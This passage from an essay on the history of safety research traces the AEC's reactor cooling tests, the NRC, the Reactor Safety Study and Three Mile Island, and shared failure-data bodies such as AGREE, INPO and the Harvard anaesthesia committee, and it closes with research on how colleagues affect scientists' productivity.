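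Researchers at Oak Ridge found that overheated cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, might swell by more than 100%, enough to block the flow of water. Industry experiments had suggested a maximum of 60%. The tubes also became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, and after 35 minutes at only 1,950°F, although manufacturers maintained that they would not shatter below 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). A limit on peak temperature alone could therefore miss the danger of prolonged heating at a lower temperature.

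Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser who led a task force on these results, learned that eight of the twelve researchers working on tests in support of LOFT would lose their jobs within months without more funding. Staff had also taken the semiscale model apart to build a better one and could not afford to put it back together. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

Layoffs had begun before the bad results, so they were probably not a punishment. But they meant that the people best able to follow up the problem were about to leave. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), as the site is now called, records in its history that its scientists wrote angry letters to Idaho's members of Congress, blaming poor policy direction. Another chapter describes them realising that they were losing their early freedom to choose their own research problems.

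The AEC tried to keep the results to itself. It did not even tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress, until two members heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. The Washington Post put the story on its front page on 26 May 1971. The publicity came at an awkward time for the AEC. Utilities feared power shortages, the Joint Committee was complaining about slow licensing, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. Seaborg now asked the budget office to restore money for research on existing reactors, which he had never done before. The budget office offered $2 million, though one of Seaborg's senior officials thought the AEC needed another $30 million or $40 million.

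### Doubts in public

On 19 June 1971, before Hanauer's task force had finished, the AEC issued interim rules. Owners had to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300°F after a pipe break. They also had to assume that any emergency coolant injected before the pressure fell would be lost, as had happened in Idaho. Some plants would have to reduce their power by 2% to 8%.

William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted that the temperature limit would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. Several members of Hanauer's task force considered the computer programs unproven. They raised these objections privately. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969, attacked the rules in public and used the cooling question to oppose a licence for a plant in Massachusetts.

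Outsiders could make such arguments before each plant's licensing board, so the AEC could have had to answer them dozens of times. It decided instead to hold one public hearing for all plants. In December 1971, before that hearing opened, the board for the Indian Point 2 plant in New York announced that it did not have enough information to grant a licence.

The hearing took up 135 days between January 1972 and July 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages. Semiscale scientists travelled to Washington, and the AEC's own experts disagreed openly about its rules. In December 1973 the AEC announced the final rules, with small but important changes that included lowering the temperature limit to 2,200°F.

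In the AEC's defence, it had paid for the tests that exposed the problem, and the manufacturers saw little need for them. Without the AEC's laboratories, much more of the evidence would have come from the companies selling the reactors. Even with them, the AEC paid Westinghouse and General Electric to test emergency cooling systems they had designed themselves, as Leyse (2018) complains in *NRC Cherry-Picking in the Post-Fukushima Era*, on the Union of Concerned Scientists' blog. Other cooling experiments had matched predictions, and engineers eventually resolved the open questions. The AEC also put the main semiscale finding into its rules within seven months, although Shaw complained that the rules were too cautious.

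This is a good defence of the AEC as a funder, but a weaker one of how it behaved once it had the results. A promoter has its own reasons to look for dangers, since a serious accident would damage the whole industry. The doubts became public because a newspaper printed the story, opponents had a legal right to contest licences, and boards could refuse to grant them. The AEC was still both promoter and regulator when this happened, so the later separation of those roles did not produce the new rules.

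### A regulator with its own research office

Critics compared having the AEC both promote and regulate nuclear power to letting "the fox guard the henhouse". Nixon, however, wanted a separate licensing agency because, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, he hoped it would license plants faster. In 1974, Congress passed the Energy Reorganization Act, which gave nuclear power development to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and regulation to the NRC, which opened in January 1975.

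The law, reprinted in the NRC's collection of nuclear statutes, *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, set up a research office inside the NRC. The office can do or commission any research that the NRC considers necessary for its work. Other federal agencies must provide research services and access to their facilities when the NRC asks, and the NRC pays their costs. The director of research can communicate directly with the commissioners, and the NRC's chief manager may not prevent it. Sandia's safety department had no such guarantee of access to its leaders. The commissioners can, however, dismiss the director at any time.

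The Idaho and Oak Ridge researchers already had the necessary expertise in 1971, but the division that controlled their budget was also responsible for building a breeder reactor. After 1975 the NRC could commission their work directly, and it had to judge whether plants were safe without having to promote them. It also had to report significant safety events at licensed plants to Congress, which made bad news harder to keep quiet, although this requirement did not cover embarrassing laboratory results.

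Congress described the office's purpose as "confirmatory assessment", meaning checking the safety claims in licence applications. The office can repeat a manufacturer's test, run an independent calculation or show that an assumption is wrong. It does not design reactors, because a regulator that developed its own design would have a stake in approving it. In 1977 Congress also asked the NRC to plan research on better safety systems, but the industry still decides what to build.

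LOFT shows both the value and the limits of this kind of research. In its first nuclear test, in December 1978, water returned to the core in 44 seconds, according to INL, and the fuel reached about 1,000°F. The test was a check on the computer program, which had predicted 90 seconds and 1,350°F. The program passed because it erred on the safe side. Time reported that Henry Kendall, a physicist with the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the test meaningless because LOFT had less than 2% of the output of a typical plant. That goes too far, but one success at a small scale did leave a lot of uncertainty about a reactor fifty times as powerful. The researchers had also tested a large pipe break, the accident that the rules were written for, but the next serious accident began with a small leak.

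The office studied questions raised by accidents as well as those from licence applications. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, looking for air leaks with a candle, set fire to some cable insulation. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, which made it a common-cause failure. The NRC has since published a summary of more than three decades of its research on such fires.

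### The Reactor Safety Study

The AEC had also spent years trying to estimate how likely a disaster was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated in 1957 that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The results of a 1965 update were even worse because reactors had grown. The AEC hired a contractor to show that such accidents were improbable, and received estimates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a catastrophe. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, writes that the AEC recognised these numbers as useless and did not publish the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the AEC refused but promised a new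 study.

Hanauer recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study. Choosing an outsider gave it some independence, but AEC staff did much of the work under Saul Levine. By the NRC's account, the study took three years and cost $3 million. It began under the AEC, which promoted nuclear power, and the NRC, the regulator, published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

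Rasmussen's team combined event trees with fault trees. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes, and analysts use it to estimate the probability at each branch.

Take an imaginary plant where a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. It has two emergency pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and either one is enough. Both need the same power supply, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. From the fault tree, the probability that emergency cooling fails is about

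0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011

If the core melts, suppose that containment fails one time in ten. The event tree then has three paths:

| After the pipe breaks | Probability per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.001 × 0.9989 ≈ 0.001 | Core survives |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.9 ≈ 0.000001 | Core melts, little radiation escapes |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00000011 | Core melts, much radiation escapes |

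A large release would happen about once in nine million years. But suppose that the containment needs the same power supply to keep its pressure down, and always fails without it. The probability of a large release is then

0.001 × (0.001 + 0.0001 × 0.1) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, nine times worse than before. Simply multiplying along the branches would miss this, as Boeing had warned in its Minuteman plan.

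The team studied two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. This was higher than most experts had expected, but the team also found that most melts would do much less harm than people feared. Small leaks mattered more than large pipe breaks, which were the main concern of the AEC's rules and of the Idaho tests. Losing all electrical power was another important route to an accident.

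### The Lewis review

The study's executive summary compared reactor accidents with earthquakes, air crashes and other disasters, and made nuclear power look very safe. The AEC's last chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. But Rasmussen's team had little data for many of its numbers, unlike poker odds, which are known exactly. In 1977 Representative Morris Udall complained to the NRC that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven outside experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study.

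Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method and urged the NRC to use it. They criticised the treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error, and thought the summary claimed far too much. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but considered the margins of error "greatly understated", as the NRC noted when it summarised their findings. They also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticism.

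The imaginary plant shows how quickly such errors grow. Its estimate of a large release comes from multiplying three numbers. If each could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about

10^√3 ≈ 54

If the same optimism affected all three, the factor would be 1,000. Science Applications, Inc., a consulting firm working for the industry, later defended the study. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the average risk estimate was probably too high by a factor of 12. But it also finds the margins of error too small by a factor of 13, which largely concedes Lewis's main point.

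The NRC published a damaging review of its own study and acted on it within four months. In January 1979 it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. The AEC had withheld its unwelcome 1965 update for years. How they handled unwelcome findings is probably the clearest difference between the two agencies, although the NRC needed pressure from Congress.

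### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two months after that retraction, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped slowly, and misleading instrument readings led the operators to reduce the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted, but the containment held, and very little radiation escaped. Within a day, researchers in Idaho had altered the pipes of the semiscale equipment to resemble the damaged plant and could provide reassuring data about a hydrogen bubble that officials feared might explode.

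The accident improved the reputation of Rasmussen's study, because the team had identified small leaks as a serious danger when most safety work still focused on large ones. The study had not predicted the exact sequence, in which operators turned down pumps they needed, and it had examined plants by other manufacturers. Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis review, later called the study "a major intellectual accomplishment" and thought it had missed no important accident sequence. He was not a neutral judge, because he ran the NRC's research office around the time of the accident.

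The overall risk figure is harder to defend. The accident at Three Mile Island came three and a half years after publication. At one in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a core melt among 100 reactors in that time would have been less than 2%. One accident isn't proof, but it suggests that the figure was too low for some plants of the time. In 1990 the NRC, with 15 more years of data, estimated that the five plants it studied were somewhat safer than Rasmussen's team had thought. But many plants had changed their equipment and training because of Three Mile Island, so the later estimate does not show that the earlier one was too pessimistic.

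The NRC had its own researchers but was slow to act on what they found. It had known since 1975 that small leaks and power failures were important, yet it began a major effort on small leaks only after the Three Mile Island accident and did not issue a rule on the total loss of power until 1988. It had also missed a more direct warning from malfunctions at other plants similar to those at Three Mile Island. Nobody had put the reports together and sent them to the people who ran the reactors. After the accident, the NRC opened an office to study operating data, and the utilities set up their own organisation.

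## Committees and academic consortia that pool failure data

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, and its staff stopped the leak after about twenty minutes, so the core survived. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors wrote memos urging it to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

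People are more likely to recognize a rare fault as a pattern when they can see many records. Suppose a valve sticks dangerously once in fifty years at each of seventy plants. Staff at one plant could work there for decades without seeing it, and might treat a single case as bad luck. Across all seventy plants, it would happen about every nine months. AT&T could gather such records internally because it ran most of the country's exchanges. In other industries, competitors, customers, hospitals and police forces each hold some of the records.

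Organisations that hold failure data have good reasons to keep it private. A manufacturer that admits to a high failure rate may lose sales, and a hospital that describes a mistake may be sued. A joint body can reduce these risks by removing names and asking everyone to contribute. Its members also have to agree on what counts as a failure, or their figures can't be combined.

### Nine spare tubes for every one in use

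Military electronics in the Second World War depended on vacuum tubes, which used a heated element inside a glass bulb to amplify or switch a current. The tubes failed often. *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer, 1956) reports that the US Navy kept nine tubes in supply for each one in operation. The Air Force could barely get 20 hours of trouble-free operation from its bombers' electronics. Up to 60% of airborne equipment shipped to the Far East was damaged on arrival. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* repeats several of these figures and adds that 60% to 75% of the tubes in communications equipment were failing. Neither book explains how the wartime numbers were collected, so they are better evidence of how serious the problem seemed than of exact failure rates.

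A later survey for the Defense Department found that radar equipment was in trouble 84% of the time. In one year, technicians replaced about 180,000 tubes in 4,000 pieces of equipment, an average of about 45 each. It wasn't obvious who should fix the problem. One company made the tube, another designed the circuit around it, and a soldier or sailor maintained the set, so each could blame the others.

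The military had started coordinating tube development during the war. *Military System Reliability* (Spiegel and Bennett, 1960) traces a series of joint committees back to June 1943. Columbia University and then New York University provided the permanent staff. By the mid-1950s, the tube committee could also offer equipment designers free advice from about 170 engineers employed by tube manufacturers. The committee's staff arranged the meetings so that the engineers could not favour their own companies' products.

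The largest study of failed tubes involved Aeronautical Radio, Inc. (ARINC), a company that the airlines owned jointly, and Cornell University. Henney and colleagues, writing while the study was under way, date ARINC's Navy contract to April 1951 and the start of Cornell's programme for the Army Signal Corps to July 1951, though later histories often date the study to 1947. In the first eighteen months, ARINC collected 45,013 tubes that technicians had removed from equipment at eight Army, Navy and Air Force bases. The bases had 489,049 tube sockets in total.

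ARINC recorded what it knew about each tube on a punched card, including why the technician had removed it, and sent many of the tubes to Cornell. It had also measured some tubes before installation and logged their hours of use. Cornell's staff inspected the tubes, tested them against military specifications, and used X-rays, microscopes or chemical analysis where necessary. By August 1954 they had tested about 100,000 tubes of 461 types, including some that manufacturers had rejected while building equipment.

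About 30% of the tubes had no defect under the specifications. In *Reliability of Electron Tubes in Military Applications*, Jervis (1954) gives ARINC's own figure as one in three and estimates that only one removed tube in six was of a kind likely to make equipment malfunction. The services might have dismissed it as an excuse if a tube manufacturer had said that military technicians were throwing away good tubes, but the claim was easier to believe from a laboratory that sold no tubes.

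The result also cast doubt on replacing every tube after, say, 1,000 hours. Tubes were most likely to fail in their first 50 to 100 hours, so replacing a working tube might make the equipment worse. The studies were less useful for comparing types of tube, because the samples came from so many manufacturers and applications. The studies also produced no new principle. Cornell found that high operating temperature was the main cause of gradual deterioration, and Jervis thought the remedy was to apply known solutions diligently.

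In another Navy study, the Vitro Corporation analysed nearly 30,000 reports of failed parts other than tubes, from late 1949 to late 1950. Repair staff filled in the forms voluntarily, and Henney and colleagues estimate that the reports covered perhaps 2% or 3% of the failures. Even 30,000 reports could give a misleading picture if technicians were more likely to report unusual failures than routine ones.

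### AGREE and the contract test

In December 1950 the Defense Department formed a temporary group on electronic reliability. The group recommended better failure reports, numerical reliability requirements, and thorough testing of new equipment before full production. It also asked for a permanent successor, and in August 1952 the department set up the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE), with members from the military and industry. L. M. Clement, its chairman in the mid-1950s, also chaired the electronics manufacturers' own reliability committee. His dual role probably helped AGREE get the industry's cooperation, but AGREE was hardly independent of the companies whose products it discussed.

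One difficulty was that reliability could be measured in many ways. Henney and colleagues list five, including the average time between failures, the hours of maintenance per hour of operation, and the share of missions uninterrupted by equipment failures. A radar set could score well on one measure and badly on another. According to the magazine Electronics Cooling, suppliers could also base their predictions on their own data, so buyers had no fair way to compare competing designs.

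The simplest way to relate these measures is to assume a constant failure rate, which means that a working device is as likely to fail in its thousandth hour as in its hundredth. If the average time between failures is θ, the probability of getting through a period t without a failure is

R(t) = e^(−t/θ)

Jervis reports that technicians removed between 1% and 3% of ordinary tubes per hundred hours of operation. Take 2%, and count only the one in six likely to cause a malfunction. Each tube then causes trouble about once in 30,000 hours. By 1953 the aiming equipment for an anti-aircraft gun used 500 tubes, so a set that needed all of them would fail about every 60 hours. Its chance of working for a full day is

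e^(−24/60) ≈ 0.67

Early tests suggested that technicians would remove improved tubes a third to a quarter as often. If malfunctions also fell to a quarter of their earlier rate, the average time between them would rise to 240 hours, and the chance of running for a full day without one would rise to about 90%.

AGREE's 1957 report recommended that the military accept equipment only after a test had demonstrated the required average time between failures, with a stated level of statistical confidence. According to Reliabilityweb's *Introduction to Reliability Engineering*, manufacturers had considered environmental tests lasting tens of hours sufficient. AGREE wanted tests lasting several thousand hours, with repeated temperature changes, vibration, and switching on and off, early enough for designers to fix weaknesses before production. Much of the report consisted of detailed test plans.

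The constant failure rate made these tests practical. Suppose a contract requires an average of 200 hours between failures. If the true average is lower, the chance of completing 460 hours of testing without a failure is less than 10%. With a constant rate, running ten sets for 46 hours each is equivalent to running one set for 460 hours, so the manufacturer can finish in two days. But if a part wears out after 100 hours, the ten-set test will miss it.

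The Defense Department adopted AGREE's recommendations and turned its tests into a military standard, and NASA and other large buyers took up the approach. According to Reliabilityweb, companies with the expensive test equipment soon achieved far higher reliability than traditional methods had allowed. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* contrasts the bombers' 20 hours without trouble with a later average of more than 950. Not all of that improvement was due to AGREE, because transistors and integrated circuits replaced vacuum tubes over the same period. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and data on failed tubes would not have produced it.

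AGREE contributed a common measure of reliability, a way to test it, and a customer that could refuse delivery. The customer probably mattered most. A committee report has little force by itself, but manufacturers had to pass the test to sell electronics to the Pentagon.

### How a shared handbook went out of date

A buyer also wants to know how reliable a design will be before anyone builds it. In November 1956 the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), a major tube manufacturer, published formulas for estimating component failure rates. These became the basis of a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, which, like many joint standards, began as one member's work. RCA's *Quality* (1969), an editorial for the company's fiftieth anniversary, claims that RCA's prediction techniques became the Defense Department's standard and that RCA was the first to carry out an AGREE demonstration test.

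MIL-HDBK-217 predicted failures by fitting a line through failure data from equipment in use. An engineer looked up a basic failure rate for each part, multiplied it by factors for temperature, quality and so on, and added the results. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, by Peter, Das and Pecht, describes what happened to these predictions as electronics changed. The 1965 edition assigned every single-chip integrated circuit the same rate, 0.4 failures per million hours. When engineers extended a later formula from 4K memory chips to 64K chips, it predicted an average of 13 seconds between failures.

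Many contracts named the handbook, so suppliers had little freedom to use other sources of failure rates, and those sources gradually disappeared. In the 1970s, researchers who studied the physical causes of failure proposed better models, but the people responsible for the handbook considered these models too complex. In the late 1980s, new formulas required figures such as the density of defects on a chip. Manufacturers regarded these figures as commercially sensitive, so the formulas never went into the handbook. Because the handbook could include only what companies were willing to reveal, it left out some of the best available information about why chips failed.

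Peter and colleagues aren't neutral, because they work at a University of Maryland centre that had urged the military to change its approach. Their conclusion that these methods have harmed reliability engineering as a whole may be too harsh, since a crude common estimate helps a buyer compare two similar radios. But the Defense Department identified the handbook as a barrier to commercial methods in 1994, and companies were still using it in 2013, 18 years after its last revision.

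Reliabilityweb credits Japanese manufacturers with the biggest later improvements in everyday products. In the early 1980s, their cars and electronics surprised Western competitors by being both cheaper and more reliable. The manufacturers had relied on continuous improvement by their own staff, which Reliabilityweb considers far more effective than following the military standards.

### A common vocabulary for computer failures

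In 1980, the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) created Working Group 10.4, on dependable computing and fault tolerance, which shared definitions and ideas more than data. Its members were computer scientists from universities, companies and public laboratories in several countries, who met regularly to discuss one another's work. Engineers in their field used "fault", "error" and "failure" almost interchangeably, so two papers could seem to disagree when they were describing different things.

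Jean-Claude Laprie, a French computer scientist, led much of the effort to define these terms. In the group's terminology, a fault is a cause, such as a damaged memory cell. An error is the incorrect state the fault produces inside the system, such as a wrong digit in a stored number. A failure occurs when the system delivers the wrong service, for instance by connecting a call to the wrong person. A fault may lie dormant for years, and a system can correct an error before it causes a failure. The failure of a component can also be a fault in the system that contains it.

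These distinctions help designers decide whether to prevent faults, remove them by testing, or let the system tolerate them. Laprie and his colleagues used "dependability" as the general term, with reliability, availability and safety among its attributes. The group published its definitions in five languages in 1992, and members extended them to security in a widely cited 2004 paper. In 2000 the main conference on fault-tolerant computing became part of a new one on "dependable systems", which is fairly good evidence that the vocabulary had caught on.

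It is harder to show that the definitions made any computer safer. They organised existing results, including SRI's work on faulty clocks and Bell Labs' on telephone exchanges. Sharing them also carried little risk for members, because a company can adopt a definition without revealing how often its machines crash. Government AI institutes can similarly share testing tools without disclosing all the results.

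### Matching police and medical records

Cornell's medical college in New York City ran a programme on how people are injured in crashes. The programme's founder, Hugh DeHaven, had published a paper in 1942 on people who survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* calls the paper a classic. If someone could survive such a fall by landing on something that gave way, a car or an aircraft might also protect its occupants by spreading the force of a crash.

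DeHaven first studied accidents in light aircraft. In the early 1950s, after Indiana's state police had taken an interest in similar questions, Cornell extended the work to cars. The police usually knew little about the injuries beyond whether someone had died, and the doctors had not seen the car. Police officers in participating states therefore photographed the damage and filled in a form about it, while doctors filled in another about each occupant. Cornell's staff matched and coded the forms so that they could count, for example, how often the steering wheel had caused a chest injury.

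In Cornell's crash records, people thrown out of their cars were about five times as likely to die as those who stayed inside, although many people at the time believed it was safer to be thrown clear. Some of the difference could arise because violent crashes are more likely both to throw people out and to kill them, but the researchers could compare crashes of similar severity. They could also see how people had got out. Many had gone through doors that burst open as the car's body bent and pulled the two halves of the latch apart.

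American manufacturers introduced stronger door latches with the 1956 models. When Cornell compared newer cars with older ones, the newer cars' doors opened less often in crashes and fewer people were thrown out. This comparison is more convincing than the original one because the latch changed for a reason unrelated to how violent a crash was. It still wasn't a controlled experiment, since newer cars also differed in other ways.

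Car makers became important sponsors of the project, and Cornell generally did not publish results by make. This probably helped keep manufacturers involved, but it meant buyers could not find out which cars were the most dangerous. Ralph Nader attacked the secrecy in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). Cornell had found out what was killing people, but not every manufacturer acted until federal standards set requirements for door latches and many other parts from 1968. According to *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries*, those standards and later voluntary changes by manufacturers account for most of the reduction in deaths that came from vehicle design in the last third of the century.

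### Eleven accidents in a million anaesthetics

Death from anaesthesia is so rare in healthy patients that a single hospital can learn little from its own cases. In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper, an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and his colleagues gathered more cases by asking anaesthetists about mistakes and near misses as well as injuries. They collected 359 preventable incidents. Human error played a part in 82% of them, and equipment failure in only 14%. Typical mistakes included failing to notice that a breathing tube had come loose.

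Nine Harvard teaching hospitals shared a malpractice insurer, which gave them a common set of claims and a financial reason to study them. Anaesthetists made up about 3% of the doctors it insured but accounted for about 12% of the money it paid out. A committee from the nine hospitals concluded that earlier warning would have prevented many of the injuries. In 1985 the hospitals adopted minimum standards for monitoring. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and continuously monitor breathing and circulation. Ventilators needed an alarm that sounded if a tube came loose.

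John Eichhorn, who had led the committee, published a comparison in *Anesthesiology* in 1989. It covered relatively healthy patients and counted only serious accidents during surgery caused solely by anaesthesia.

| Period | Patients | Serious accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1976 to June 1985 | 757,000 | 10 | 5 |
| July 1985 to June 1988 | 244,000 | 1 | 0 |

The accident rate fell from one in 75,700 to one in 244,000. But the second rate depends on a single accident. If the standards had made no difference, each of the 11 accidents would have had a 24.4% chance of falling in the later period, because that is when 24.4% of the patients had their operations. The probability that at most one would fall there is

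0.756¹¹ + 11 × 0.244 × 0.756¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

so chance alone would produce a result at least this good about one time in five. For the deaths, the corresponding figure is about one in four. The hospitals had also begun to use pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood through a clip on the finger. The idea behind them came from Takuo Aoyagi, an engineer at a Japanese medical equipment company, and had nothing to do with the Harvard committee.

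A randomised trial would separate these effects, but it would have to be enormous. In a Danish trial published in 1993, researchers assigned 20,802 patients to have surgery with or without a pulse oximeter. Oximeters detected far more cases of low oxygen, but the two groups had similar rates of death and serious complications. At Harvard's earlier accident rate, the trial would have had about 0.3 accidents, so it was too small to confirm or rule out the kind of benefit Eichhorn hoped for.

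Anaesthetists adopted the standards anyway. The American Society of Anesthesiologists approved similar ones in 1986. The decision seems reasonable because the monitors were fairly cheap and warned of a known cause of death. Ellison Pierce, a former president of the society, had helped start the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation in 1985. The foundation brought together anaesthetists, nurses, equipment makers and insurers, paid for research, and published a newsletter about hazards.

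The society also persuaded insurers to let researchers read their files on closed malpractice claims. Breathing problems accounted for 522 of the first 1,541 claims, and 85% of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. This strongly supported better monitoring of breathing. However, researchers could not tell from the files how common such accidents were, because the files left out patients who never made a claim and nobody knew how many operations the claims came from.

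### The nuclear operators' private inspectors

After the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had a strong reason to care about one another's plants, because another serious accident at any of them could lead the government to close them all. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operated a nuclear plant joined. INPO collects reports of malfunctions, works out which ones matter to other plants, and sends out recommendations. Had it existed in 1977, it could have warned other plants about the relief valve that stuck open at Davis-Besse, as one later did at Three Mile Island.

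INPO also inspects its members. Teams that include staff from other utilities spend a couple of weeks at a plant, watch people work and rate the plant's performance. Plant staff can speak more openly than they might to the NRC, because INPO can't fine them and doesn't publish the results. But INPO shows the ratings to the chief executives of other utilities, whose opinion the plant's owner probably values most, so a poor rating is embarrassing. Ratings can also affect what a utility pays for insurance.

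INPO's inspectors had criticised Peach Bottom, one of the two plants in Rasmussen's risk study, for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done too little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors bluntly that management was at fault, and the two top executives soon left. Peer pressure from INPO was therefore stronger after the regulator acted, and it might have achieved little without the shutdown order.

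Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per plant in 1980 to around one or fewer by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC had also tightened its rules, and operators had gained a lot of experience. Outsiders can't easily separate these influences because INPO's plant evaluations are private. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold some INPO reports it held from a campaign group that had sought them, partly because INPO might otherwise stop providing them.

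Ten years later, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the cooling water. The NRC had warned the industry about boric acid in the 1980s, and another plant had found cracks in similar parts of its reactor in 2001. This time Davis-Besse's owner had received the warnings, but it asked to postpone the inspection, and the NRC agreed to a delay of several weeks.

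## How much depended on gathering talented people

Perhaps Bell Labs and SRI succeeded because they employed unusually able people, and their ownership, funding and committees explain very little. At Bell Labs, Hamming shared an office for a time with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. At SRI, Lamport worked with two colleagues who each solved part of the problem of faulty computers.

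That claim could mean several things. Great researchers might succeed almost regardless of where they work. They might each be more productive when they work near one another. Or good institutions might attract good researchers, in which case money, freedom and reputation produce results partly through hiring.

A list of famous laboratories is consistent with all of these explanations. Bell Labs had roughly 840 people in formal research in 1965. Suppose each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a foundational result in any year, and would have had the same chance elsewhere. On average, Bell Labs would have produced one about every 14 months, while a laboratory of 20 equally able people would have produced one every 50 years. Bell Labs would have looked special even if working there did not improve anyone's chance of a foundational result.

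To separate the effect of researchers' talent from the effect of their surroundings, economists study researchers whose surroundings changed because they moved or because a colleague died or lost a job. These studies count papers, patents and citations, mostly in biomedicine and commercial invention, and none of them measures safety. Sandia's safety department would barely register in these counts, because much of its work was secret and its aim was to prevent accidents.

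### Inventors in large clusters

Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, published an influential estimate in 2021. He used US patents filed between 1971 and 2007 to relate each inventor's output to the size of the local cluster, meaning the inventors in the same field and city. After allowing for lasting differences between inventors, he found an elasticity of 0.0676. Doubling the size of a cluster would therefore multiply an inventor's patents by

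2^0.0676 ≈ 1.048

which is an increase of nearly 5%. In a cluster ten times as large, the increase would be about 17%.

Moretti also studied Rochester, New York, where Kodak declined after 1996 as digital photography replaced film. The city's high-tech cluster shrank by about half. Inventors there who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography became about a fifth less productive, relative to inventors in other cities. But Kodak's decline could have hurt them in other ways, for example by driving away investors and suppliers.

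An inventor whose career is taking off may move to a large cluster, and a local subsidy may increase both the number of inventors and the number of patents. Moretti therefore ran two further tests in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* to show that cluster size was the cause. According to a comment on the paper by Wiebe (2026), both tests contained serious mistakes. The first looked at inventors who changed cities but did not use the change in cluster size that came with the move. Wiebe rebuilt the test and found no effect. The second relied on yearly changes in the number of inventors in other cities, but the data had not been sorted by city, so the program subtracted one city's figure from another's. Once Wiebe corrected this, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

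The American Economic Review, which had published the original paper, printed the comment in July 2026. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe describes eight more problems. One concerns the test of whether inventors in larger clusters produce better patents, measured by citations. Moretti's code added 0.00001 to the citation counts before taking logarithms, so on the log scale, going from no citations to one counts as much as going from one to 100,000. When Wiebe added 1 instead, the effect changed from positive to negative.

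Clusters may still help inventors. The data may record some moves wrongly, which could hide a real effect, and the Rochester case is not among Wiebe's ten problems. But inventors in big clusters may patent more because of who they are, and Moretti's paper no longer rules that out.

### Losing colleagues

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants. Most professors were civil servants, and by the end of 1934 German universities had lost 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians. Some departments lost many people and others lost nobody, for reasons unrelated to how productive the remaining scientists were. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2008) used these differences to measure how much scientists depend on their colleagues, following the physicists, chemists and mathematicians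 at all 33 German universities and technical universities from 1925 to 1938.

Waldinger found no sign that the scientists who stayed in the worst-hit departments became less productive, as they should have if proximity matters. Neither the number nor the quality of the lost colleagues made a measurable difference, even within a specialism such as theoretical physics. But when a coauthor of average quality left, a scientist's output fell by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, though only if the two had published together in the previous four years. After losing a very good coauthor, scientists also produced less of the work they did without that person, so the missing joint papers don't account for the whole decline.

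Nazi Germany is an unusual test case because the scientists who stayed may have taken over posts and money from those who left, which could have masked some of the harm. Still, a strong local effect should have been visible after losses on this scale.

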